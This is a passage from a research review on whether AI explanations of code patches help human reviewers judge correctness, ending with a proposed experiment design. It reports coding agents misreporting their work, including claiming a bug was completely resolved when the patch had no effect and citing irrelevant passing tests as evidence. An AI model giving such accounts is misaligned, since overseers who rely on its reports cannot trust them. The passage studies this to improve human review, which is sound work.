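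The ground truth is also imperfect, because a project's decision to merge a change doesn't prove that the change is correct. Maintainers may merge code with a bug nobody has noticed, and, as the METR reviews suggested, they decide partly on style. Participants in this experiment also seem to have judged more than correctness, since about 55% of the reasons they gave concerned maintainability, which includes readability. A participant who accepted badly named code might have been right that it worked and still have disagreed with the project's decision.

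The text also differed from the explanations that repair tools attach to their fixes. It gave reasons for a reviewer's verdict, which could be for or against the change, while a fix explanation almost always gives reasons to accept the patch. The changes ranged from renaming to new algorithmic logic, and the researchers did not select them as repairs for known defects. The results are therefore better evidence about AI code reviewers than about repair tools. But if comments encourage deference, the risk is probably greater with a repair tool, because deferring to its explanation almost always means accepting the patch.

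### Reading takes time, even when total time stays the same

Gao and colleagues found no significant difference in review time between the displays (p = 0.57), and the AutoSD study found none between patches with and without a trace. Even so, reading the explanations probably takes extra time, given the length of the text.

At a typical reading speed of about 240 words a minute, the 320 words of comments would take 80 seconds to read. The median review with comments lasted 124 seconds, which would leave 44 seconds to read the code, decide and write a reason. Participants who saw only the verdict took a median of 132 seconds for those tasks. The code explanations would bring the reading time to over three minutes, yet half of the reviews with them took 130 seconds or less. Most participants must therefore have skimmed or skipped much of the text, or spent less time on the code. The researchers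 measured only the total time, so we can't tell which.

The times also varied too widely to reveal a modest difference. Individual reviews took from 11 seconds to more than 19 minutes. In a pilot with five people, some finished suspiciously quickly, so the researchers made the written reason compulsory. One participant in the main study still completed all nine reviews and three questionnaires in just over four minutes, and the analysis includes everyone.

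*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) collected 72 reviews from 29 people, all but one of them working developers. The researchers planted problems in the programs, from misleading documentation to logic errors. Participants wrote a review from scratch, started from one written by ChatGPT, or started from one that listed every planted problem and that the researchers presented as automatically generated.

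Neither kind of ready-made review saved a significant amount of time, even when it was complete and correct. The researchers attribute this to developers having to interpret each comment and check it against the code. Developers who trusted the complete list could have submitted it unchecked, so the lack of a significant time saving suggests that many did check it. Developers were also no more confident in their reviews, perhaps because a list of problems doesn't help anyone understand the program as a whole.

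Starting from a ChatGPT review also tended to focus developers' comments on the lines it mentioned, while developers who worked from scratch covered a wider range of code. The reviews contained 42% of the planted problems on average, and the developers who started from them reported a median of 50%, the same as those who worked without help. The first group therefore found few planted problems beyond those in the review. An explanation beside a patch could have a similar effect if it draws attention to the lines it discusses and the flaw is somewhere else. The comparison is loose, though, because these developers were searching whole programs for problems, not judging whether one patch was correct.

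Reviewers who take longer do not necessarily read more closely. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) tracked the eye movements of 32 software practitioners while they reviewed four Python files. People had written all the code, but the researchers labelled some parts as the work of a fictional AI tool and included the prompt that had supposedly produced them. Each part was labelled for some participants but not for others.

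The label made people look at the code for longer. It added about five seconds to an average of 15 for one six-line passage, and about 15 seconds, or 60%, for a more complex 25-line passage. But the distance their eyes jumped between resting points did not change. Short jumps are a sign of detailed, line-by-line reading, so participants seem to have spent longer on the labelled code without reading it in finer detail. Many said in interviews, however, that they had been more thorough.

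This experiment varied a label and a prompt, not an explanation, and the researchers did not score whether participants found the planted faults. Fourteen participants said they had used the prompt, and seven of them treated it at least partly as a requirement. Those who did looked back and forth between the prompt and the code to check that the code did what the prompt asked. This suggests that a statement of what the code should do can be worth the time it takes to read, because it gives a reviewer something to test the code against, which the professionals in the AutoSD study said its traces lacked.

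### Meta's trials with patches in real reviews

The best evidence on review time comes from everyday work at Meta, the owner of Facebook, where engineers must review one another's code before it goes into use. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (Maddila, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that reads a reviewer's comment and writes a patch to address it. The patch appears under the comment, usually after passing automatic checks and tests. The tool is meant to save work for the engineer who wrote the code, who can apply the patch with a click.

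Before introducing the tool widely, the company ran two randomised trials in late 2024 to check that it did not slow reviews down. Both compared reviews with patches from GPT-4o to reviews with no AI patches. In the first, which began in October, both authors and reviewers could see the patches. In the second, which began in November, each patch was collapsed for reviewers, who could still open it.

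| Change compared with reviews without AI patches | Patches visible to reviewers | Patches collapsed for reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Time the code spent in review | +5.5% (p = 0.029) | +0.42% (p = 0.86) |
| Time reviewers spent looking at it | +6.7% (p < 0.001) | +1.24% (p = 0.66) |
| Total time from submission to closing | +3.0% (p = 0.095) | +0.26% (p = 0.67) |

The paper's text gives the second figure in the first trial as 5.5%, apparently repeating the one above it, but the increase is significant either way. Maddila and colleagues found that reviews took longer when the tool displayed more patches, even if people looked at them without accepting or rejecting them. Engineers who had asked the author for a change said they also felt compelled to read and check any AI patch for it before approving the code.

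Collapsing the patches appears to have removed most of this burden, and the company adopted that design. But the second trial is less conclusive than its small percentages suggest. Based on a calculation from the reported p-value, the true change in the time reviewers spent looking could plausibly be anything from a fall of about 4% to a rise of about 7%, a range that includes the increase in the first trial. The company also tested the two designs one after the other, without randomly assigning reviewers to them.

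The trials varied whether reviewers saw patches, but not whether the patches were explained. An explanation might shorten the check by directing the reviewer to the important line, or lengthen it by adding claims to verify. The researchers also did not measure whether reviewers who spent longer caught more mistakes, so the extra time may have been worthwhile. The only indirect evidence is that code authors applied a patch for 10.71% of the suitable comments when reviewers could see the patches and 10.53% when the display collapsed them. The reviewers' checking did not noticeably change how many patches went into the code, although it could have changed which ones.

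## What happens when the explained answer is wrong

The AI in Gao and colleagues' study gave the right verdict on every change, so participants never had a wrong verdict to catch. Reviewers of machine-generated patches do see wrong patches, usually alongside text giving reasons to accept them. An explanation can help them if it looks different when the patch is wrong or makes the patch easier to check.

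### How far a convincing explanation should change a reviewer's mind

Suppose a tool writes 100 patches, of which 60 are correct. Its explanations look sound for 90% of the correct patches and 80% of the wrong ones, so 54 correct patches and 32 wrong ones have sound-looking explanations. A reviewer who finds nothing wrong with one of these 86 explanations can justifiably be 63% sure that the patch is correct (54 out of 86), up from 60% before reading it.

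If the explanations look sound for only 40% of the wrong patches, then 16 wrong patches and 54 correct ones have sound-looking explanations, and a reviewer's justified confidence that such a patch is correct rises to 77%.

| Explanations look sound for | Belief if the explanation looks sound | Belief if it looks unsound | Right verdicts per 100, going by the explanation alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of correct and 80% of wrong patches | 63% | 43% | 62 |
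| 90% of correct and 40% of wrong patches | 77% | 20% | 78 |

The rule behind these figures is Bayes' theorem, which is simplest in terms of odds:

odds after reading = odds before × (share of correct patches with sound-looking explanations ÷ share of wrong patches with sound-looking explanations)

Suppose 60 of 100 patches are correct. If explanations look sound for 90% of the correct patches and 80% of the wrong ones, a sound-looking explanation raises the probability that a patch is correct from 60% to 63% (odds of 1.5 × 90/80 = 1.69). If they look sound for only 40% of the wrong ones, the probability rises to 77% (1.5 × 90/40 = 3.38). If they look sound for every patch, the probability stays at 60%, however detailed the explanations are. A reviewer who becomes 85% sure in the first case is more confident than the evidence justifies.

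Reviewers also read the code, of course, but if one model wrote both, a tidy explanation beside a tidy patch usually adds even less.

Making checks faster can help even when explanations of wrong patches look sound. If a full check takes 20 minutes and exposes every wrong patch, but reviewers do it only 30% of the time and otherwise accept, they accept 70% of wrong patches. If the explanation includes a two-minute test, reviewers might run it 80% of the time instead of the full check and otherwise accept. They would then accept only 20% of wrong patches if the test exposes all of them, but 80% if it exposes only a quarter, which is worse than without the test. For the uploads patch, a suggested test with `../../etc/passwd` would be unhelpful because the patch passes it.

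### How often coding agents describe a wrong patch as a working one

*ExplainBench* (Pan, Kang and colleagues, 2026) measured what recent coding agents' explanations convey. A coding agent is a language model with tools for searching a codebase, editing it and running commands. The researchers took five agents from the top 20 on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard in February 2026 and collected the explanations these agents wrote after finishing 297 of that benchmark's issues.

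They scored each explanation by giving it to another language model, GPT-5-mini, and asking multiple-choice questions about the bug and the patch. The model did not see the patch, so it had to rely on the explanation. There were four kinds of question:

| | Whole program | Single function |
|---|---|---|
| What the code should do | Which condition belongs in the blank in this test? | Which expression best describes the developers' change? |
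| What the patch does | What happens when this test runs before and after the patch? | Which expression has a different value after the patch? |

The whole-program questions used property-based tests, which try many inputs and check a general rule. For the uploads function, such a test might generate file names and check that the program never opens anything outside `/srv/uploads`. The researchers confirmed that each test failed on the original code and passed with the developers' fix. They ran each agent's patch to get the correct answers about it.

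Every question also included the option to say that the explanation was insufficient, and GPT-5-mini chose it when the researchers gave it blank explanations. As a further check, two of the researchers answered 40 of the questions. Their agreement with GPT-5-mini reached 0.7 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

The most important result here is that, for 79.30% of the patches that failed the property-based test, GPT-5-mini concluded from the explanation that the test would pass. This is almost the 80% in the invented example. Even if the explanation of every correct patch suggested that the test would pass, such an explanation could justifiably raise a reader's confidence that a patch is correct from 60% to only about 65%.

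That estimate is for a language model that saw only the explanation. A person with the code open might notice more. The wrong patches also failed a test that the researchers had built with access to the developers' fix, which a reviewer would not normally have.

Having the code open does not always help, though. One agent had to make pylint, a program that checks Python code for faults, skip its search for duplicated code when a setting was zero. The agent added two lines that return early in that case and said in its explanation that the issue was completely resolved. Pan and colleagues think the patch looks reasonable, but it has no effect on the bug because the tests that reproduce the bug never run the changed method.

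In another case, the fault was in Django, a framework for building websites. Django should raise an error if a list of data directories includes an application's own default directory, but it missed the duplicate when the list held a path object instead of a string. The agent changed a neighbouring check, which looks for entries that appear twice in the list. In its explanation, the agent reported that all 59 tests had passed, including two new ones. Like the passing test in the invented AutoSD trace, this evidence looks relevant but has nothing to do with the fault.

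The agents that fixed the most issues did not necessarily explain their fixes best. Trae-agent ranked first for fixes but fourth for explanations, and the reverse was true of OpenHands. This is partly because OpenHands must summarize its actions and their results before it can submit a patch, whereas trae-agent has no place for a summary in its submission step and often writes little or nothing. The overall score therefore partly reflects whether an agent writes an explanation at all.

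### An auditing agent that runs more tests

Pan and colleagues built a second agent to audit the explanations. It receives the issue, the patch and the explanation, writes new tests, and runs them on the code before and after the patch. It can also trace which functions lead to the changed code. If the results contradict the explanation, the agent revises it and cites the evidence, and if they agree, it adds a note on what it checked.

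In the Django case, the auditor ran the program with a path object equal to the default directory, and the error still did not appear. The auditor added this result to the explanation as an important caveat, which a reviewer could confirm by running the same case.

The audit raised explanation scores by 10.9% on average and cost about five US cents per explanation. All five agents improved, mainly on the whole-program questions. The researchers sorted the changes in 60 audited explanations from the two agents that gained most. The auditor added a description of how the code behaves before and after the patch in 46% of cases, a note of which parts stayed the same in 26%, and example values in 17%. Only 5% of the changes concerned edge cases, where plausible patches such as the uploads one tend to fail.

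The average score combines all four kinds of question, so the 10.9% does not measure the fall in the number of wrong patches that appear successful. No human reviewers used the audited explanations. An audit that misses the fault could even do harm. If the auditor tried only the original attack on the uploads function, it would add a truthful confirmation to a false explanation, giving a reviewer more reason to believe the explanation.

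Readers can't easily recognise a poor account by how complete it seems. In *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (2026), people rated accounts of what AI agents had done. When a language model wrote the account directly from the agent's log, raters were positive about its completeness in 73% of cases but disagreed that it was faithful to the log in 46%. When a system first organised the log step by step, 97% of its accounts received positive overall ratings, compared with 31% of those written directly from the log. These ratings concern faithfulness to the agent's actions, not whether its result was correct.

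### Trivia questions with right and wrong answers

The best controlled evidence on how people respond to wrong answers with explanations comes from outside programming. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 308 adults in the United States answered factual questions with help from "Theta", which the researchers introduced as an AI system similar to ChatGPT. One question was whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil.

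Each participant answered eight questions, each with two possible answers. For each question, Theta gave its answer alone, with an explanation, with three clickable sources, or with both. Every participant saw each type of response twice, once with a right answer and once with a wrong one. The researchers randomly matched questions to response types and did not tell participants that Theta was right half the time.

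The researchers produced the explanations by asking ChatGPT why the right answer was correct and, separately, why the wrong answer was correct. Each explanation therefore supported the answer it came with, as an explanation of a fix does. The sources were real web pages, which the researchers found mostly accurate.

The d' and c values in the table count agreement with Theta as accepting a patch. These values and the accuracy figures are approximations calculated from the published averages.

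| Theta's response | Agreed when right | Agreed when wrong | d' | c | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 | −0.61 | 44.5% |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 | −0.86 | 47.7% |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | +0.15 | −0.55 | 52.6% |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% | +0.10 | −0.79 | 51.5% |

Explanations made people more likely to agree with Theta, whether it was right or wrong. d' also rose a little, but Kim and colleagues report no significant difference between the effect of explanations on agreement with right answers and their effect on agreement with wrong ones. The pattern mostly matches explanation A, the invented one that shifts only acceptance bias. The d' values in the first two rows are negative because the researchers chose questions that most people in a pilot got wrong, so the wrong answers tended to sound more plausible.

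Explanations also raised people's confidence on a seven-point scale, from 4.55 to 5.26 when Theta was right and from 4.92 to 5.47 when it was wrong. People who saw only the answer wrote a follow-up question in 71% of cases when Theta was right and 65% when it was wrong. With an explanation, both figures fell to about 28%.

The explanations did little to help participants tell right answers from wrong ones because they looked equally sound in both cases. For responses without sources, participants rated how well the response justified its answer at 5.52 out of 7 when the answer was right and 5.51 when it was wrong.

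Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. The one about Brazil answered yes, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share roughly half. People agreed with 69.7% of wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself and with 83.3% when it did not. As with AutoSD's failed trace for BIP002, a visible flaw helped warn people of the error.

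Even so, about seven in ten participants agreed with a wrong answer when its explanation contained a contradiction. No explanation of a right answer contained one, so a contradiction was conclusive evidence that the answer was wrong. The researchers did not assign contradictions at random, and only three questions had them, so the size of their effect is uncertain.

Unlike explanations, sources on their own raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones, and this difference was statistically significant. When Theta was wrong, people also took longer with sources, spending 1.39 minutes on a question compared with 0.89 minutes when they saw the answer alone.

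Adding an explanation to the sources undid much of their benefit on wrong answers, raising agreement from 68.2% to 76.9%. It also raised agreement with right answers, from 73.4% to 79.9%. On these figures, sources alone give higher accuracy when Theta is right less than about 57% of the time, and the combination gives higher accuracy above that. If accepting a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one, as it often does with security patches, sources alone remain the better choice up to a higher threshold.

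Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a source. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source still agreed with it most of the time, but they answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% when they had sources and didn't open them. People chose whether to click, so those who did may have been more careful anyway. Some of the benefit of sources may also have come from their presence alone.

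### When checking is worth the effort

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people who follow a wrong answer have often chosen to, even if not consciously. They can do the task themselves, check the AI's answer or simply accept it. Accepting takes almost no effort, so people check only if checking is easy enough or a right answer is valuable enough. On this account, many explanations fail because reading and checking them takes about as much work as doing the task.

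The researchers tested this with mazes with four possible exits, only one of which was correct. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people had managed alone in pilot studies. For some participants, the program also highlighted the AI's path through the maze. When the AI was wrong, this path passed through a wall.

In the first study, with 340 participants, the highlighted path reduced overreliance in large mazes (50 by 50 squares) but made no notable difference in small (10 by 10) or medium (25 by 25) ones. The researchers had also predicted a reduction in medium mazes, so the result only partly supports their account. Without a path, people followed wrong suggestions more often as the mazes grew harder.

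Two further studies varied how hard the explanation was to check. For example, some participants got written directions ("left, up, right") instead of a highlighted line, while others saw the section beyond the wall in a different colour. The easier the explanation was to check, the more it reduced overreliance. In a fourth study, with 114 participants, people followed fewer wrong suggestions when correct answers earned more money, which suggests that overreliance responds to incentives.

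In the mazes, however, the explanations made errors unusually easy to spot. Every wrong path crossed a wall, so anyone who traced it to the end would find the error. The researchers deliberately arranged this because faulty explanations would have made the comparison harder to interpret. An explanation of a fix, like the one for the uploads patch, is not guaranteed to reveal an error.

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues more broadly that an explanation improves decisions only as far as it lets a person verify the answer. The paper reviews 29 combinations of task and explanation from earlier studies, checking whether people working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. By the paper's classification, five of the explanations allowed verification, and all five produced this gain. Only three of the other 24 did, and in those studies people did just as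 well with only the AI's answer and its stated confidence.

This pattern is neat enough to deserve some suspicion. Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification after the results were known, and a borderline case could have been classified either way. The maze studies are stronger evidence because the researchers set in advance how much effort checking would take. Kim and colleagues' results also fit the account, since sources gave people a way to check and explanations alone did not. Kaufman's finding that descriptions in ordinary language did not help programmers judge assertions overall fits it as well.

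According to Fok and Weld, explanations that describe the AI's reasoning usually fail in one of two ways. The AI may give a credible reason for a wrong answer, as in the AutoSD case ARHE105. Or it may reach a right answer by faulty reasoning. A reader who spots the fault may then wrongly reject the answer, or at best has to solve the problem from scratch.

They also argue that, for a single decision, it hardly matters whether an explanation shows how the AI reached its answer, as long as the reader can check the explanation. For patches, this means a summary written afterwards could help as much as a faithful debugging trace, provided its claims about the code are true and easy to test.

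### From mazes and trivia to patches

A patch is harder to verify than the answer to a maze. One good path is enough to prove that an exit is the right one, but a patch can run successfully once and still fail on other inputs. Fok and Weld describe a closer comparison, in which the viewer must decide which of a maze's three exits has the shortest route. They predict that drawing the route to the AI's chosen exit would not help, because the viewer would still have to find the routes to the other two. Similarly, a claim that a patch is correct covers every input, and an explanation usually shows only a few.

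Showing that a patch is wrong can take much less work than showing that it is right. Running the uploads patch once on the input `....//....//etc/passwd` is enough to show that it is wrong. A reviewer who reads an explanation in favor of a patch therefore has the harder claim to verify, whereas a critical review, or an audit like the one in the Django case, can give the reviewer a counterexample. The cost-of-checking account suggests that critical text should be more helpful for telling correct patches from wrong ones, though none of these experiments tested that on patches.

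Reviewers can also run the code, which gives them evidence that doesn't depend on the explanation. Kim and colleagues' participants could not test a fact about Brazil this way. But *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) points out that coding agents now write their own tests and use the results while repairing the code. When they do, a passing test that comes with the patch is not an independent check. Running the old and new programs side by side can uncover further differences, but someone still has to decide which behaviour is right.

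The main reason to expect reviewers to do better than people answering trivia questions chosen to be hard is that many reviewers know which behaviour is right. General programming experience did not protect Eladawy and colleagues' participants, so expertise probably helps most when it concerns the particular program. Reviewers with that expertise also have the least need of an explanation.

The share of wrong answers also differs. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, as were a fifth of the maze suggestions. Wang and colleagues estimated that only 11% of plausible patches for SWE-bench Verified are wrong. At that rate, a reviewer who spends ten minutes checking each patch would need about 90 minutes to find each wrong one, even if the check never missed. If half the patches were wrong, it would take 20 minutes. The reasoning of Vasconcelos and colleagues implies that reviewers will check less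 as tools improve, unless checking gets easier at the same rate or mistakes have worse consequences for them. Accepting most patches on trust may then be a sensible use of their time, but it leaves them most vulnerable to the rare wrong patch with a convincing explanation.

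## Designing an experiment that can answer the question

None of the patch experiments so far gives acceptance rates for both correct and wrong patches, with and without an explanation. Existing methods would be enough to measure all four rates, and Kaufman's study of assertions has most of the right structure. It paired each of 26 short functions with one correct and one incorrect assertion, and showed each assertion either alone or with one of four kinds of comment. That made 260 combinations, and each programmer judged ten of them. A decisive study could use patches instead of assertions, with a few other changes.

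### Crossing explanations with correctness

As Gao and colleagues recommend for a follow-up to their own study, the experimenters should cross the amount of explanation with correctness, so that every kind of text appears beside both correct and wrong patches and yields both acceptance rates. Three levels of explanation and a control text make four conditions:

| Text beside the patch | What a reviewer of the uploads patch would see |
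|---|---|
| None | The changed lines only |
| Short explanation | One sentence saying that the patch removes `../` so that requests stay inside the directory |
| Full explanation | The diagnosis, the change and the reason it should work |
| Control text | As many words as the full explanation, but no evidence |

Kaufman's results are a reason to keep the short explanation, even though dropping it would make the experiment cheaper. A one-sentence explanation always leaves something out, and Kaufman tested comments that left out part of what the assertion required. Programmers were right 54.3% of the time with these comments and 62.7% of the time with no comment. That difference may be due to chance, but they were significantly less accurate with the incomplete comments than with exact ones, and more confident than with no comment (4.25 out of 5 against 3.99).

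Everything else on the screen should stay the same, including the name of the tool, because the students in Amsterdam followed a label whether or not it led them to a correct patch. In every condition, reviewers should say whether the patch is correct, with "unsure" as an option, and then rate their confidence.

### Patches and explanations from real tools

The wrong patches should be ones that repair tools produced and that pass the project's tests. Errors planted by hand would measure how well reviewers spot the kind of mistake an experimenter thinks of. The source of the patches also matters for automatic checkers. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* reports a re-evaluation of nine patch-checking methods on 1,988 plausible patches from one tool, only 83 of them correct. The methods based on similarity or machine learning did worse than before. Human reviewers may well have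 the same trouble when they move from one tool's patches to another's, so the patches should come from several current tools.

Ideally, each bug has one correct and one wrong patch, so that correct patches can't be easier to judge merely because they belong to easier bugs. Each reviewer should see only one of the two, because comparing them could reveal which is correct.

Half the patches would be wrong, a far higher share than reviewers usually see. The even split gives the most information about wrong patches for a given number of judgments, but it probably makes reviewers warier than they are at work. The measured acceptance bias will therefore transfer less well to practice than the measured discrimination.

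The tool that wrote the patch should also write the explanation, before anyone has decided whether the patch is correct. It should get only what it would have in normal use, such as the bug report, the code and the visible tests. If the experimenters told the tool that a patch was wrong, it might hint at the flaw or defend the patch more cleverly. They should use one prompt and one word limit for all patches and keep the first explanation, because choosing among several would let their knowledge of which patches are correct influence the choice.

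### A control text that carries no evidence

If reviewers accept more patches when they see a full explanation, they may have learned something from it, or seeing a confident paragraph may have been enough to persuade them. Psychologists separate these two possibilities by using placebic explanations, which look like explanations but add no relevant information.

For the uploads patch, a control text might read:

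> This patch resolves the reported vulnerability in `read_upload`. It adds one line at the start of the function, before the line that builds `path`. The new line calls `replace` on `name` and stores the result in `name`. The rest of the function is unchanged. The function is now secure and still works as intended.

This text has 57 words, the same as the full explanation. Everything in it is either visible in the changed lines or an assurance that could accompany any patch. The difference in results between this text and no text estimates the effect of assurance and length alone, and the difference between the full explanation and this text estimates the effect of the explanation's specific claims. Because those claims can mislead, the experimenters have to make both comparisons separately for correct and wrong patches.

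Some evidence suggests that the control is worth including. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) reviews earlier studies with people, one of which found that placebic explanations strongly increased agreement with an AI classifier, and another that they could cause misplaced trust. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) found that explanations of energy forecasts raised confidence without improving accuracy, and a placebo text suggested that the presence of text was responsible. The judges were language models standing in for human readers, so this result is only weak evidence about people.

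Their placebo was an explanation written for a different case. That would work badly for patches, because reviewers would easily notice that the text described the wrong function and might think the tool had failed.

### Deciding which patches are correct

Hidden tests are the best place to start. The plan for *Helpful or Harmful?*, the vulnerability study whose small pilot was mentioned earlier, uses them. Participants repair vulnerable Python programs and can run a visible set of tests as often as they like. When they submit, the system runs a second set, called Ghost Tests, once and doesn't show the result. The visible tests cover the documented attack, and the hidden ones try variants. For the uploads function, a hidden test might request `....//....//etc/passwd`.

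The researchers check that the original vulnerable code fails each hidden test and that independently validated correct patches pass it. They count a patch as a "fake fix" if it passes the visible functional tests but fails a security test. In the planned main study, 60 freelance developers will each work on two programs with a language model's help and two without. Because this compares having a model with not having one, it won't show whether explanations help reviewers, but experimenters studying that question could run the same kind of hidden tests on their candidate patches before any reviewer sees them.

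Hidden tests can show that a patch is wrong, but passing them doesn't prove it correct. Recorded failures also need checking. In *Decided or Open?*, Nafis (2026) looked at generated patches that exactly copied the developers' own fix and so should always pass. On the same set of bugs, the archive used in the study recorded 33.5% of GPT-4's copies as failures, compared with 2.5% of another model's. An experimenter who trusted those records would have labelled many correct patches as wrong.

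Automatically generated tests also cannot replace carefully chosen ones. *On Reliability of Patch Correctness Assessment* (2018) collected labels for 189 patches from 35 professional developers and found that two test generators exposed fewer than a fifth of the wrong patches.

So people have to judge the patches that survive, and they disagree. In the 2018 study, five reviewers judged each of the 189 patches, and all five agreed on only 118. In *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2025) tried to improve agreement by giving raters a shared rubric for each bug. Each rubric states the root cause, lists what a valid fix must do and gives examples of acceptable and unacceptable solutions.

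In a preliminary study at Google, three raters judged 52 patches for five bugs, each using a rubric they had written themselves. Their agreement was only 0.31 on Fleiss's kappa, a counterpart to Cohen's kappa for three or more raters. Three new raters using shared rubrics reached 0.66 on the same patches. This improvement may somewhat overstate the benefit of shared rubrics, because the first raters wrote them after discussing their disagreements about these patches.

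The main study had 115 patches for 48 bugs, and all of them made the originally failing test pass. Three raters judged each patch independently with a shared rubric and agreed unanimously on 81 (70.4%). The reasons for the other 34 disagreements were:

| Reason | Patches |
|---|---|
| A rater overlooked a requirement in the rubric | 15 |
| The patch made unnecessary changes | 9 |
| The rubric was unclear or incomplete | 8 |
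| Raters disagreed about whether the code worked | 2 |

Some of this is avoidable. Google's rubrics covered more than correctness, and one example requires a particular way of initialising a variable. For an experiment on correctness, the rubric should cover only whether the patch removes the defect and preserves the intended behaviour, which would prevent most arguments about unnecessary changes. Raters could also tick off each requirement so that they overlook fewer. They should not see the tools' explanations, which might persuade them too.

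A sensible rule would be to call a patch wrong only if the experimenters can name an input on which it fails, and correct only if it passes every hidden test and all three raters accept it. The experimenters could still show reviewers some of the contested patches, but should score them separately. The drawback is that patches that experts agree on are probably easier to judge, so reviewers may tell correct patches from wrong ones better in the experiment than they would at work.

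Accepting doubtful labels would be worse. In the 2018 study, about 11% of the labels that tool builders gave their own patches differed from the independent developers' labels. If 10% of the labels in each group are wrong, a true gap of 60 points between the acceptance rates for correct and wrong fixes shrinks to 48, and any effect on that gap also shrinks by a fifth. The experiment would then need about 56% more judgments to detect the effect.

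### Assigning patches to reviewers

Twenty-four bugs, with two patches each and four text conditions, give 192 combinations of patch and text. Each reviewer could judge eight patches from eight different bugs, one correct and one wrong in each text condition. A computer can draw up the schedule so that each combination gets the same number of reviewers and each condition appears equally often early and late in the session. To randomise whatever the schedule leaves open, the experimenters should use a Fisher–Yates shuffle, which repeatedly draws one of the remaining items at random and so makes every order equally likely. Gao and colleagues recommend it after the sorting error in their own study.

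When every reviewer works in all conditions, differences in how strict reviewers are largely cancel out. But a full explanation might teach a reviewer to look for path traversal, and they may still look for it in the next patch, which has no explanation. This would make explanations look less useful than they are. As a check, experimenters can compare reviewers on their first patch alone, though that comparison will be much less precise.

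### Estimating the change in discrimination

The analysis should predict each accept-or-reject answer from the kind of patch and the text beside it. For a comparison of full explanations with none, a logistic model would be:

log odds of accepting = a + b × correct + e × explained + i × (correct × explained) + reviewer + patch

The log odds are the logarithm of the ratio between the chance of accepting a patch and the chance of not accepting it. "Correct" is +0.5 for a correct patch and −0.5 for a wrong one, and "explained" is 1 with an explanation and 0 without. An explanation raises the log odds of acceptance by e on average, and the interaction, i, is how much more it raises them for correct patches than for wrong ones. The interaction is the answer to the report's question, and a positive value means explanations help reviewers tell correct patches from wrong ones.

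The two invented explanations from earlier show how e and i differ. In log odds, explanation A raised acceptance by 0.89 for correct patches and 0.81 for wrong ones, so e is 0.85 and i is 0.08. Explanation B raised acceptance of correct patches just as much but lowered it for wrong ones, so e is 0.10 and i is 1.58.

A probit model, which replaces log odds with z values, fits signal detection theory more exactly. *The Modified Imitation Game*, a study of how well people spot pretenders, uses a probit model in which an interaction with the item's true type is a change in d' and terms without the type reflect response bias. For explanation A, the probit interaction is 0. The method also extends to "unsure" answers, without counting them as either accepting or rejecting. *Metacognition for Spelling in Higher Education Students with Dyslexia*, for example, estimates one d' and two cut-offs from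 a three-step rating.

The last two terms are random effects. They account for reviewers who are generally lenient and patches that generally look convincing, and they stop the model from treating repeated judgments as independent evidence. Kaufman's models include both. An experiment on explanations should also let the effect of the explanation vary between reviewers and between patches, because AutoSD's traces seem to have helped with some wrong patches and hurt with another.

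### How many judgments are enough

The usual target is 80% power in a two-sided 5% test, which means that the experiment has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of the chosen size. Suppose explanations raise the wrong-patch acceptance rate from 40% to 60%. The number of independent judgments for each condition is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.4) ÷ 0.2²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The result is about 95 with an explanation and 95 without.

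That would show that reviewers accept more wrong patches, but they might be accepting more correct ones too. To compare the two changes, the experimenters have to estimate four rates instead of two. Suppose acceptance of correct patches stays at 60% while acceptance of wrong ones rises from 40% to 60%, an interaction of 20 points. The middle term of the formula doubles, so the number of judgments needed in each of the four cells also doubles, to about 189. Detecting an interaction of ten points would take about 754 per cell.

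Several judgments from one reviewer in the same cell provide less information than the same number from different reviewers. With four judgments per reviewer in each cell and a correlation of 0.1 between them, the number of judgments needed rises by a factor of 1 + 3 × 0.1, to about 245. This figure is cautious if every reviewer works in all cells, because each reviewer's general leniency would cancel out when cells are compared. It is about right if reviewers differ mainly in how they respond to particular combinations, such as a wrong patch with a persuasive explanation.

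About 62 reviewers could provide these 245 judgments, but each would have to judge 16 patches for two text conditions, or 32 for all four. Kaufman settled on ten assertions per person because participants in a pilot lost attention after that. It is better to recruit more reviewers and give each of them one patch per cell.

More reviewers can't make up for too few patches, though. Suppose, as a guess, that the effect of an explanation varies from patch to patch with a standard deviation of 15 points. To detect the same 20-point interaction and be able to generalise to other patches, the experiment would need:

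| Correct and wrong patches (of each) | Judgments per cell |
|---|---|
| 8 | No number is enough |
| 12 | About 710 |
| 24 | About 300 |
| 48 | About 230 |

With 24 bugs, about 300 reviewers would judge eight patches each. At six minutes a patch, roughly the pace of the AutoSD study, that comes to 48 minutes per person and 240 hours in all. This is a lot of programmers' time, but a company that reviews thousands of machine patches could spare it. The calculation uses percentage points and the model uses log odds, so the experimenters should confirm the sample size by simulating the whole experiment.

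Researchers should also decide how to interpret a null result. With 189 independent judgments per cell, the 95% interval around the interaction extends about 14 points either way, so a result near zero would not rule out a useful benefit or a worrying harm. Narrowing the interval to five points either way would take about 1,475 judgments per cell.

### Reviewers, time and pay

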